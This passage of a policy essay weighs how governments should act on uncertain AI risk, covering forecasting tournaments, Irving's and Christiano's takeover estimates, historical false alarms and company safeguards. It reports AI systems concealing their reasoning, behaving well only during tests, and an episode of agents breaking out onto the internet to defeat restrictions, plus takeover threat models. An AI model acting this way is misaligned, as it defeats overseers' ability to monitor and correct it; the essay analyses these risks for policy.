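Process rules do burden companies, however. Casper and colleagues call the burden of accidentally making some companies register a model "practically negligible". That is plausible for filling in a form, but less plausible for an independent assessment of every advanced system. They reply that the leading developers have already promised to do much of this work. Critics also fear that the information these rules produce would lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only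 if people found the information persuasive, which is what advocates of evidence-based policy say they want.

Some of the researchers whom the paper criticises have moved in the same direction. In 2024 a group of 17 led by Rishi Bommasani argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. They proposed four milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks, but Casper and colleagues found the milestones too vague for anyone to tell when researchers had reached them. In 2025 Bommasani and 19 co-authors, including Narayanan, argued in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published in the journal *Science*, that policy should help generate evidence as well as draw on it. Among other things, they wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to be more open about their safety practices, monitor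 harm after release and protect outside researchers who examine AI systems.

This is close to Casper and colleagues' list, and it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that reducing uncertainty should be a policy goal. The two groups therefore agree on much of what governments should do first. They leave open what a government should do if it adopts all these measures and the decisive evidence still does not come in time.

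### Irving's case for acting before the answers arrive

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the research nonprofit Resolution, expects several of the most basic debates about AI's future and safety to remain unresolved until it is too late to change course. He previously worked on AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind, then became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, published in TIME on 3 October 2026, he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent. He thinks people's actions over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. He wants people to stop letting the unresolved debates distract them from urgent decisions, and to pause AI development now.

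Irving says survival depends on what AI can do, what it is motivated to do and how people act. As Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises the essay, he thinks an AI system would need only four types of skill to kill everyone:

- hacking, to take over computers and move between them
- persuasion, to get people to act for it
- concealing its thoughts, which he says the newest models do more often
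- planning and coordination among many AI agents

He adds that companies deliberately train for abilities very close to these. That makes the danger easier to imagine, but it does not show that an AI system would want to use them this way.

Irving presents his 50 percent as a sign of how much remains unsettled, not as a precise figure, but open questions alone do not imply a probability of 50 percent. Suppose three independent questions about AI each have an even chance of a bad answer. The probability of catastrophe is 12.5 percent if it requires all three bad answers and 87.5 percent if any one is enough. His estimate therefore depends on how he thinks the dangers combine.

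Irving's claim about timing has a clearer basis, which he explained in a June interview with Tom Reed for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*. The leading companies plan to train models to have good characters, use AI to help supervise AI, and monitor the results closely. Irving thinks this could work, but all the evidence for it comes from models that are still below human level in important ways, and he expects a "phase shift" when AI surpasses the people supervising it.

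Irving saw a smaller version of this problem at DeepMind, where he and his colleagues trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. When they then trained it to write poetry, it still avoided racism in factual answers but readily wrote racist poems. They could correct Sparrow and try again. Irving points out that developers can always do this with a weak model, but may get no second chance after a serious failure to align a very powerful one.

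This argument combines the hardest assumptions of both economic models, that people would learn the most important facts only by using the technology (Gans) and that they might be unable to go back (Acemoglu and Lensman). The roboticist Rodney Brooks disagrees. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023), he thinks the dangers will not be sudden and people will have time to change course. If he is right, governments can tighten rules as they learn. Small failures can reveal a general problem, as Sparrow shows, but that example cannot establish whether the next failure will also be small.

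One difficulty for Irving's position is that if nobody can study superhuman AI without building it, a pause may end with the same questions still open. His answer is to look for knowledge that does not require building it. Resolution plans to use mathematics and scaled-down experiments that imitate the problems of supervising something smarter than oneself. A proof that one method of control must fail would be useful even if it did not show which method works, because companies could abandon the failed method before relying on it. In the example of the published model, waiting was worthwhile only if the tests caught more than one danger in six. A pause likewise needs research with a reasonable chance of success, and Irving's case is strongest if governments fund that research as well as stopping the training.

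He thinks the economic losses from a pause would be bearable. He told Reed that companies have barely begun to learn how to use existing models, so the economy could keep gaining from them for years even if nobody trained a better one for a decade. He admits that a pause would give up the additional benefits of stronger models. He thinks superintelligence could come within two or three years but allows that it might take 10 or 20, which would give researchers more time without a pause.

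### When rules are hard to undo

Option value can also be a reason to postpone a rule. Suppose a danger has a 10 percent chance of being real, and researchers will know by next year whether it is. A rule adopted now would prevent a loss of 20 this year if the danger is real, and would cost 1 a year if it is not. If the government can repeal the rule after a year, it should adopt it, because the expected benefit is 2 and the expected cost is 0.9. If the rule would last 20 years whatever researchers found, the expected cost would rise to 18 and the government should wait. But even the 20-year rule would be worth adopting if the loss it prevented this year were greater than 180.

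Unnecessary rules can persist, and companies may react before a rule even takes effect. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35 percent when it seemed the law might make more companies liable for faulty products. Casper and colleagues accept that regulation and liability can creep beyond their original purpose. But governments also undo rules quickly. President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it after taking office in January 2025. How long a rule lasts depends partly on its form, since a president can cancel an executive order alone but needs Congress to repeal a law.

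The LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress depends on a wave of investment that would not easily return. On this view, a pause in development would scare investors away and leave only the slow improvement of computer chips to drive AI forward. wolajacy thinks never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk, and so considers a permanent pause a disaster in itself.

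Investors might well leave during a pause, but cheaper chips would gradually reduce the money needed to start again, so a long delay is more likely than a permanent stop. Many people could still die during that delay if AI would have cured diseases sooner. If investors did leave, developers would at least have less money to stockpile chips for a sudden advance after the pause. People who want to keep the option of advanced AI open need to know whether lost investment or stockpiling is more likely, because lost investment is a reason to keep a pause short and stockpiling is a reason to end it slowly.

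## What forecasts and past warnings show

Any decision about how long to hold AI back depends partly on forecasts, and some of them are now old enough to check. The largest collection comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which also produced many of the figures people quote about extinction from AI.

### The tournament and its numbers

The organisers recruited 80 specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and 89 "superforecasters", who had an unusually good record of predicting events up to two years ahead. From June to October, participants made forecasts alone, then debated them in teams, at first within their own group and later with the other group as well. Forecasts about 2100 could not be checked in time to pay the winners, so the organisers also offered money for giving persuasive reasons and for correctly predicting other participants' answers.

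According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster at 1 percent. The two groups disagreed least about nuclear war and most about AI, where the medians were 3 percent for AI experts and 0.38 percent for superforecasters. Individual answers about AI varied far more than the medians did. A commenter under *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* calculated that about 90 percent of the answers lay between one in a million and 37 percent.

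Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. Some participants blamed the format, in which they typed comments to a dozen mostly anonymous teammates. One recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply and forgetting the subject in the meantime. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters.

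About 42 percent of the specialists, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and disease, so some of the disagreement may reflect different views of how dangerous the world is in general.

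The wording of a question can matter even more. When researchers asked members of the public for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages, their estimates of the chance of extinction fell by a factor of about a million. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute expected a weaker effect on the tournament's participants, because most of the specialists already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But even a tenfold drop would turn 3 percent into 0.3 percent. The medians show roughly how worried each group was, but they are a poor guide to the size of the risk.

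### Why discussion did not bring them together

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people and more discussion. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, it recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls, and each group learned to summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent, but three of the six people who lowered their estimates said this was because politicians and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

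Misunderstanding therefore explains little of the gap. The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The Institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5 percent of the gap.

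Part of the difficulty is that different facts would change different people's minds. The Institute gives the example of a worried person at 25 percent who would drop to about 6 percent after one piece of good news, and a sceptic at 1 percent who would rise to about 3 percent after one piece of bad news. If both happened, their estimates would be quite close. But each thinks the news that would move them is only 20 percent likely, and the two pieces of news probably concern different subjects. The worried participants cared most about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power.

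The groups agreed more than their headline figures suggest. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that by 2100 AI would surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30 percent, and the worried group at 40 percent. They differed mostly on timing. The worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by about 2045, and the sceptics by about 2450. If human control will last only two more decades, there may not be time to wait for better evidence, as there would be with four centuries.

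Several sceptics said their own estimates were alarming. One called a 1 percent risk high, and another thought a 1 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity deserved the same policy response as a 25 percent chance. That holds for cheap measures, which would be worthwhile at either probability, but is less plausible for a long halt. Similarly, a town by a river should build a levee if the risk of a flood is 1 percent, but move to higher ground if it is 25 percent.

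### What the forecasters got wrong about AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. AI had improved much faster than either group expected. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| What AI systems achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
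|---|---|---|
| Their score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Their score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Their score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four results were independent, they would favour the specialists' view of AI by about 65 to 1, because the specialists' forecasts made the whole set about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' forecasts did. But all four depend on the same progress in language models, so together they are closer to a single result, which would favour the specialists by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. That is a reason to trust the specialists somewhat more about the pace of AI, but not to ignore the superforecasters.

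Both the superforecasters and the specialists expected too much of green technology, so the superforecasters were not simply slow to believe in new technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals did no better than two mechanical rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The success of the no-change rule gives some support to sceptics who start by assuming that the world changes slowly. AI, though, was improving rapidly, and forecasters who assumed that this trend would soon fade did badly.

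The Forecasting Research Institute also found no significant link between forecasters' accuracy and their level of concern about any of the long-term risks. Neither the worried nor the sceptical can therefore dismiss the other side as bad forecasters. The test was weak because only a few of the questions were about AI, and skill at predicting hydrogen prices may not help in judging whether people will keep control of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no practical test can reveal skill at forecasting very rare events.

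### Capability is only part of the danger

The psychologist Steven Pinker, who has publicly doubted AI for longer than most, took part in a 2022 email exchange about whether language models would keep improving as developers made them larger. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that Pinker and several others were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Scott Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

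Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate in September 2026. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026) because he thinks such debates reward clever insults and whichever side the audience already favours. He stood by his claim that most stories of AI doom are "preposterous". In October Alexander replied that Pinker had found it implausible in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that AI would get much more intelligent than it already was. In 2023 Pinker noted that chatbots could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and wrote of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

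After three such mistakes, a fourth prediction that AI is about to stall deserves little weight. But Pinker's main argument in 2026 is a different one, that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and that it can learn facts about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answers that abilities tend to rise together. The models best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and predicting political events, and psychologists have found a similar pattern in rats and primates. This is good evidence that AI will not remain a collection of narrow skills, but it is weaker evidence that a system could do without slow experiments, and it is no evidence about what the system would try to do.

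*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* identified four things that divided its participants: how soon AI will far surpass people, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. Mistakes about capability bear mainly on the first. Suppose a sceptic gives a 10 percent chance that AI will far surpass people by 2050, and a 2 percent chance of catastrophe if it does. The overall risk is 0.2 percent. If recent progress persuades the sceptic to raise the 10 percent to 80 percent, the overall risk rises eightfold, to 1.6 percent, which could justify measures that looked wasteful before. But for the overall risk to reach 20 percent, the sceptic would also have to raise the chance of catastrophe if AI far surpasses people from 2 to 25 percent, and benchmark scores cannot justify that change.

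Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, returned in November to the other side's record. He noted that 2027 was about six weeks away and that Alexander had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario whose authors considered 2027 the most likely year when they published it. The scenario has not failed yet, because in the version that ends with human extinction the AI kills people in mid-2030, and the authors said their median dates were later than their most likely one. Such forecasts may also be hard to prove wrong. The same commenter who worked out the tournament's range notes that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gave an 80 percent range of 2027 to 2195 for the arrival of superintelligence. That range honestly reflects how little he knows, but it extends beyond the lifetime of anyone alive today.

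The quarrel between Alexander and Pinker matters less for policy than its tone suggests. In the satire *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) observes that both men consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it. She also quotes Pinker describing Alexander's estimates as "moods with decimal points".

### Newer panels, and Christiano's warning

Since 2025 the same researchers have regularly surveyed a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. In a mid-2026 round, they asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the probability at 0.08 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2100 if AI progresses slowly,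 and at 1 percent by 2030 if it progresses rapidly.

AI systems have started making such forecasts too. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) reports that they probably now match skilled human forecasters on one standard test. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project in which AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5 percent by 2030 and under 5 percent by 2050. Their skill at questions that resolve within months does not guarantee that they can judge this risk, for the same reason that a good record did not settle the matter among human forecasters.

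In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts surveyed in late 2025 judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk carried at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. Noetel (2026) reports in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that they answered in three rounds. The standing panel's median for 2030 was at least ten times lower, even if progress is rapid, but the two surveys measured different things. The 24 risks range from familiar harms such as fraud and loss of privacy to AI systems with unintended goals, and an outcome can be catastrophic without killing 800 million people, so the 10 percent is not an estimate of the chance of human extinction.

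In November 2026, Paul Christiano gave three lectures in Toronto. Christiano helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback, used to run AI safety at a US government institute, and had just joined OpenAI's board. He began by saying there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems pursuing goals would be in charge and people could no more stop them than one person could stop the American military. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he called this "something like a coin flip" if development goes on as fast as possible.

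A few days later, in an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk of AI takeover over the next year nearer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. He wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him as saying they should stop "right now".

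| Who | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI | To 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI | To 2100 | 0.38% |
| Expert panel, if progress is slow | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | To 2030 | 0.08% |
| Expert panel, if progress is rapid | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | To 2030 | 1% |
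| AI forecasters | AI kills about a billion people | To 2030 | Under 0.5% |
| Christiano | AI takeover | To late 2027 | About 10% |
| Christiano, at full speed | AI takeover | To late 2029 | About 50% |

A takeover need not kill anyone, and Christiano said only that many deaths were reasonably likely. If half of all takeovers would kill more than a tenth of humanity, his figure for the coming year becomes 5 percent, which is still five times the panel's median for the whole period to 2030 with rapid progress. So the definitions explain only part of the difference. Christiano knows the technology better than most people on any panel, and he is warning about an industry whose leading company has given him a seat on its board, which are both reasons to take him seriously. But his number is a personal judgement like the others, and he has no checkable record of forecasting takeovers.

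Christiano's claim about superintelligence will be tested fairly soon. Suppose developers do not slow down, and a reader is evenly torn between Christiano's one-in-three chance that superintelligence arrives within the year and a sceptic's one in a hundred. If it arrives, the reader should become about 97 percent confident in Christiano's view. If it does not, that confidence should fall only from 50 to 40 percent. Anyone who says in late 2027 that a year without superintelligence has refuted him will be mistaken, unless they have other evidence.

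Harford doubts that exchanging such numbers is a good way to begin a serious conversation. He describes a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never asked whether customers would want it in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Even a perfectly accurate forecast could have been useless to the company. A government that accepted Christiano's 10 percent would likewise need to know how he thinks a takeover might happen before deciding what to guard against.

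### Warnings that failed and warnings that came too early

In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) sees the alarm over AI as the latest in a long series. He recalls that after the First World War a British prime minister expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation, and that in 1979 the scholar Hans Morgenthau thought the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war. These failures count heavily against people who were nearly certain, but much less against anyone who claimed a 10 percent risk, because five independent 10 percent risks would all fail to materialise 59 percent of the time. Some of the predicted disasters may also have been avoided because people acted on the warnings.

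Health and environmental regulation offers more cases, and humanity survived the mistakes. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms, in which regulators had supposedly acted against a trivial or imaginary danger. Hansen and colleagues had collected the cases for a 2007 article by searching the literature and asking experts. Hansen and Tickner judged that only four were genuine false alarms. One was the American swine flu campaign of 1976, when the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and a small number of them developed a paralysing nerve disease. Another was saccharin, a sweetener that gives rats bladder tumours through a process that does not occur in people. The other two were restrictions on irradiated food and fears about a disease of corn. In most of the remaining cases, the danger was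 real, scientists had not settled the question, or regulators had never acted.

The result does not mean that only 4 or 5 percent of precautions are unnecessary. The list began with complaints, so it leaves out needless rules that nobody complained about and products that companies never developed because they expected trouble. Hansen and Tickner also excluded cases where scientists were still unsure and cases where a rule removed one danger but created another. Both exclusions are defensible for judging whether regulators imagined a danger, but the second leaves out some of the most important failures if the question is whether a precaution did more good than harm.

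Their chapter appeared in the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2013, twelve years after the first. Most of the case studies in the two volumes describe the opposite error, acting too late on a real hazard. In 1898 a British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reported that asbestos dust was harming workers, but Britain did not ban the last types of asbestos until 1999. The editors mostly picked hazards that had proved real, so the volumes show how much harm delay can do but not how often early warnings are right.

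These cases resemble AI only in some ways. With asbestos, doctors could count sick workers, and a ban that came a century late still protected the next generation. If people lost control of AI, they might be unable to measure the harm this way or to protect the next generation with a late ban. Manufacturers could also replace asbestos in most of its uses, so banning it early would have meant giving up much less than halting AI would.

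### Germany's reactors

A precaution against a real danger can kill more people than it saves. After the 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima plant, Germany shut down eight of its 17 nuclear reactors within months and closed the last three in 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly records from power plants to estimate what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost power, and that the additional air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

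An international group of experts estimated in 2005 that the Chernobyl disaster would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to it. By that figure, closing Germany's reactors would have saved lives on balance only if they would otherwise have caused a disaster on that scale about every three and a half years. Some estimates of Chernobyl's death toll are several times higher, but nobody thought Germany's reactors were nearly that dangerous.

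The deaths came from closing reactors while continuing to burn coal. If Germany had closed coal plants first, or replaced the reactors with wind and solar power, the same precaution would have cost money but caused far fewer deaths. Similarly, the harm done by halting AI depends on what people do in the meantime, such as whether researchers can still use existing models to develop drugs. But engineers had decades of experience with reactors, so German politicians could have compared the dangers of nuclear power and coal before they decided. Nobody can make that kind of comparison for advanced AI. The worst reactor accident would also have spared most of the world, while an AI disaster might not.

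### Rutherford and Szilard

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get useful power from splitting atoms was talking "moonshine". The speech annoyed the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who read about it in London. Soon afterwards, by his own account, he realised while crossing a street that if an atom hit by one neutron released two, each could split another atom, and the reaction would grow by itself. He patented the idea in 1934 and later assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Less than 12 years after Rutherford's speech, the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan.

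People who fear AI like to cite Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power because a leading expert was confident and wrong. Rutherford was right that the methods he knew used far more energy than they released, but he treated the limits of those methods as limits of nature. Hattiangadi's argument that nobody can say how a machine would build something smarter than people has the same weakness. But one famous error doesn't show how often experts are wrong when they dismiss an invention, and people rarely retell the many cases in which the invention came to nothing.

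Szilard was uncertain too. He spent years testing the wrong elements, and in December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty that it no longer needed to keep the patent secret. That same week, chemists in Berlin were reporting the experiment that revealed nuclear fission in uranium. When Szilard heard about it, he sent a telegram asking the Admiralty to disregard his letter.

Early in 1939 Leo Szilard and the physicist Isidor Rabi went to see Enrico Fermi, who thought a chain reaction in uranium was only a "remote possibility". Rabi asked what he meant, and Fermi said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent is not remote if we may die of it. Szilard later recalled that he and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that the reaction would work and taking precautions.

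The precautions had mixed results. Szilard asked physicists to stop publishing their findings so that Germany could not use them, but a French group published anyway. He then helped persuade President Roosevelt to take atomic weapons seriously, and worked on the American project himself, because he feared that Germany would get the bomb first. At the end of the war, the Allies learned that German scientists had not even built a working reactor. Szilard had been right about the physics but had overestimated Germany's progress. In 1945 he organised a petition against using the bomb on Japan without warning. Governments that hurry to build advanced AI because a competitor might build it first could make the same mistake, though they could also be right about the competitor.

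Szilard and Fermi had an advantage over people who disagree about AI, because both knew that whether a chain reaction was possible depended on how many neutrons a splitting uranium atom gives off. In March 1939, Szilard and Walter Zinn ran an experiment at Columbia University and estimated about two neutrons for each atom. Fermi's team got a similar result around the same time, and Szilard and Fermi were soon designing a reactor together. After eight weeks of trying, the 22 people in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* found no question whose answer would settle their disagreement.

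## What each view implies for preparation

The 22 participants in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* never agreed on how dangerous AI is. Governments and companies still have to decide what to do, and people can often support the same measure while disagreeing about the danger. The table lists six kinds of measure, from cheapest to most expensive, and shows where supporters of four views stand on each. Where a view's supporters have not discussed a measure, the entry gives what their argument implies.

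| Measure | Go ahead, since nobody can foresee the effects (Cowen) | Restrict only on good evidence (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Prepare, since nobody can rule catastrophe out (Gowers, MacAskill) | Stop, since catastrophe is likely (Yudkowsky and Soares) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not enough |
| Disclosure and incident reports | If the burden is light | Yes | Yes | Not enough |
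| Resilience | Yes | Yes, as the main defence | Yes | Little use against superintelligence |
| Safeguards triggered by a danger sign | If companies volunteer | Yes for testing, case by case for limits on release | Yes | Not enough |
| Slowing or capping AI | No | No, except perhaps for fully automated AI research | If the delay is useful and rivals slow down too | Yes, as a step towards stopping |
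| A halt or ban | No | No | Only at a high estimate, and if rivals join | Yes |

### Research and disclosure

Cowen opposes slowing AI development but has funded alignment research, and Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund it too. Such research is worth funding even if catastrophe is very unlikely. Suppose a $1 billion programme would remove only a hundredth of the risk of a catastrophe that kills eight billion people, and a government values each life at $1 million, far less than American regulators do. By the levee formula, the programme is worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe exceeds about one in 80,000. The superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38 percent is about 300 times that. The programme could still be a mistake if it encouraged companies to deploy dangerous systems sooner, so the choice of research to fund matters more than the choice of risk estimate.

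Disclosure rules are the next cheapest measure, and California and New York have adopted them. *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in the payments news site The Paypers, describes both laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks explaining how they assess and limit serious dangers. It also protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires similar frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

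These are process rules in Casper and colleagues' sense, since they produce evidence without forbidding anyone to build a model. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible loses little by accepting them, because New York's duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The fine is also a weak deterrent, because it is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company the law covers.

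A reporting deadline is also useless until the company notices an incident. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a September 2026 press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, recounts an episode, made public in July, in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found a way onto the internet and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. The senator's office was arguing for a ban, but someone who rejects a ban could cite the same episode in favour of better monitoring.

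### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor think resilience gets too little emphasis as a defence. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute suggests better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and trials in which trusted experts use AI to try to make dangerous compounds, so that officials can find gaps in defences. They also want schools, hospitals and power grids to get the kind of AI-assisted security testing that technology companies can afford. Most of these measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI, so resilience easily passes their test that a policy should help even if the risk is negligible.

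Kapoor and Narayanan support their optimism with the history of automated tools that search software for flaws. Years before language models existed, these tools could find flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone could download them, including criminals. Defenders still came to rely on them more than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, with 15-year-olds able to take down leading shopping sites. This history is encouraging for computer security, where a company can patch a flaw after an attack, but less encouraging for engineered diseases, because nobody can protect a population that quickly.

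People who fear loss of control have a further reason to want these defences. Irving thinks an AI system would need to hack computers and persuade people before it could kill everyone, and each secure network or refused DNA order would make that harder. The further the system surpasses the defenders, the less these measures would help. People who expect AI to become only somewhat more capable than humans therefore have more reason to want resilience than those who expect a sudden leap far beyond human ability.

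The main obstacle to resilience is political. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the American government has done little, even on transparency, audits and legal protection for outside safety researchers, which both they and their opponents support. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather repair ordinary policymaking, and they warn that governments will otherwise "be forced to take extraordinary actions". But their preferred policy depends on whether governments will make that repair. Someone who doubts that they will has a reason to support restrictions that would be unnecessary in a better-run country.

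### Commitments that depend on a danger sign

Companies can also agree in advance to add safeguards, or stop, if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. These promises are often called if-then commitments. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers specify these abilities in their safety frameworks. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training create and use biological weapons.

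Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, points out that promises to take precautions if AI develops a dangerous ability suit people with a range of beliefs about AI progress. A sceptic who expects the ability never to appear also expects never to have to act on the promise, while a worried person gets protection if the ability does appear. But the promises work only if tests can detect the ability, and the foundation thinks such tests are "not on track" for the role people expect them to play.

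Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model is dangerous, and a test catches 70 percent of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 7 percent. If the test catches only 30 percent of dangerous models because they have learned to behave well during tests, a pass lowers the chance only to about 15 percent. In both cases, a company that waits for proof of danger would go ahead, while one that acts unless it can rule out danger would apply its safeguards.

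The better rule depends on what the safeguards cost. Suppose a dangerous model would cause a loss of 100, and safeguards costing 1 would prevent half of it. They are worth having if the chance of danger exceeds 2 percent. If they cost 20, the threshold would rise to 40 percent. Being unable to rule out danger can therefore justify a cheap safeguard without justifying an expensive one.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI acted on doubt

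In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than it had used before. These protections, called ASL-3, are the third level in Anthropic's safety policy and are meant for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not established that Opus 4 could do this. But the model did clearly better than its predecessor on related tests, and some outside testers said it behaved differently from anything they had tested, so Anthropic "could not rule out" the need for ASL-3.

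The policy places the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe. According to Anthropic's announcement, the higher protections apply if a model reaches the threshold or if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic said it also acted early because it wanted the protections ready before they were needed and expected the first version to have faults that only use would reveal. It noted that tests take longer as models approach the threshold, which means that a company insisting on a clear result would wait longest when the danger was most plausible. The higher protections did not apply to Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that did not come close to the threshold.

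The protections included AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for ways around these filters. It also put in place more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems, since a thief would have to copy a very large file. The company described the extra computing as "moderate" and said the filters would sometimes block legitimate questions, though it could exempt vetted organisations. It reserved the right to remove the protections if Opus 4 proved less capable than feared. Because the decision imposed a small burden and could be reversed, it fits the 2 percent case far better than the 40 percent one.

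OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 with ChatGPT Agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. The company gave the system a "High" rating even though, according to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was the threshold for that rating.

The evidence was mixed. Seven experts, who each spent three to five hours with a version that would not refuse requests, rated its success on biological tasks at about 7.7 out of 10 on average. They thought it could cut days of research to minutes, but that its mistakes could set a moderately experienced person back by months. Another group of experts found that it gave no significant help beyond existing resources in designing new and workable biological threats.

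OpenAI's most interesting argument was that its earlier models were already close to the threshold, so improvements that each looked minor could together carry a model across it. If each new model raised a novice's chance of success by a fifth, no single release would look alarming, but six in a row would nearly triple the chance. A company that compares each model with a fixed threshold, and not just with the previous model, will notice the total increase, which is one answer to Vredenburgh's worry about judging each release alone.

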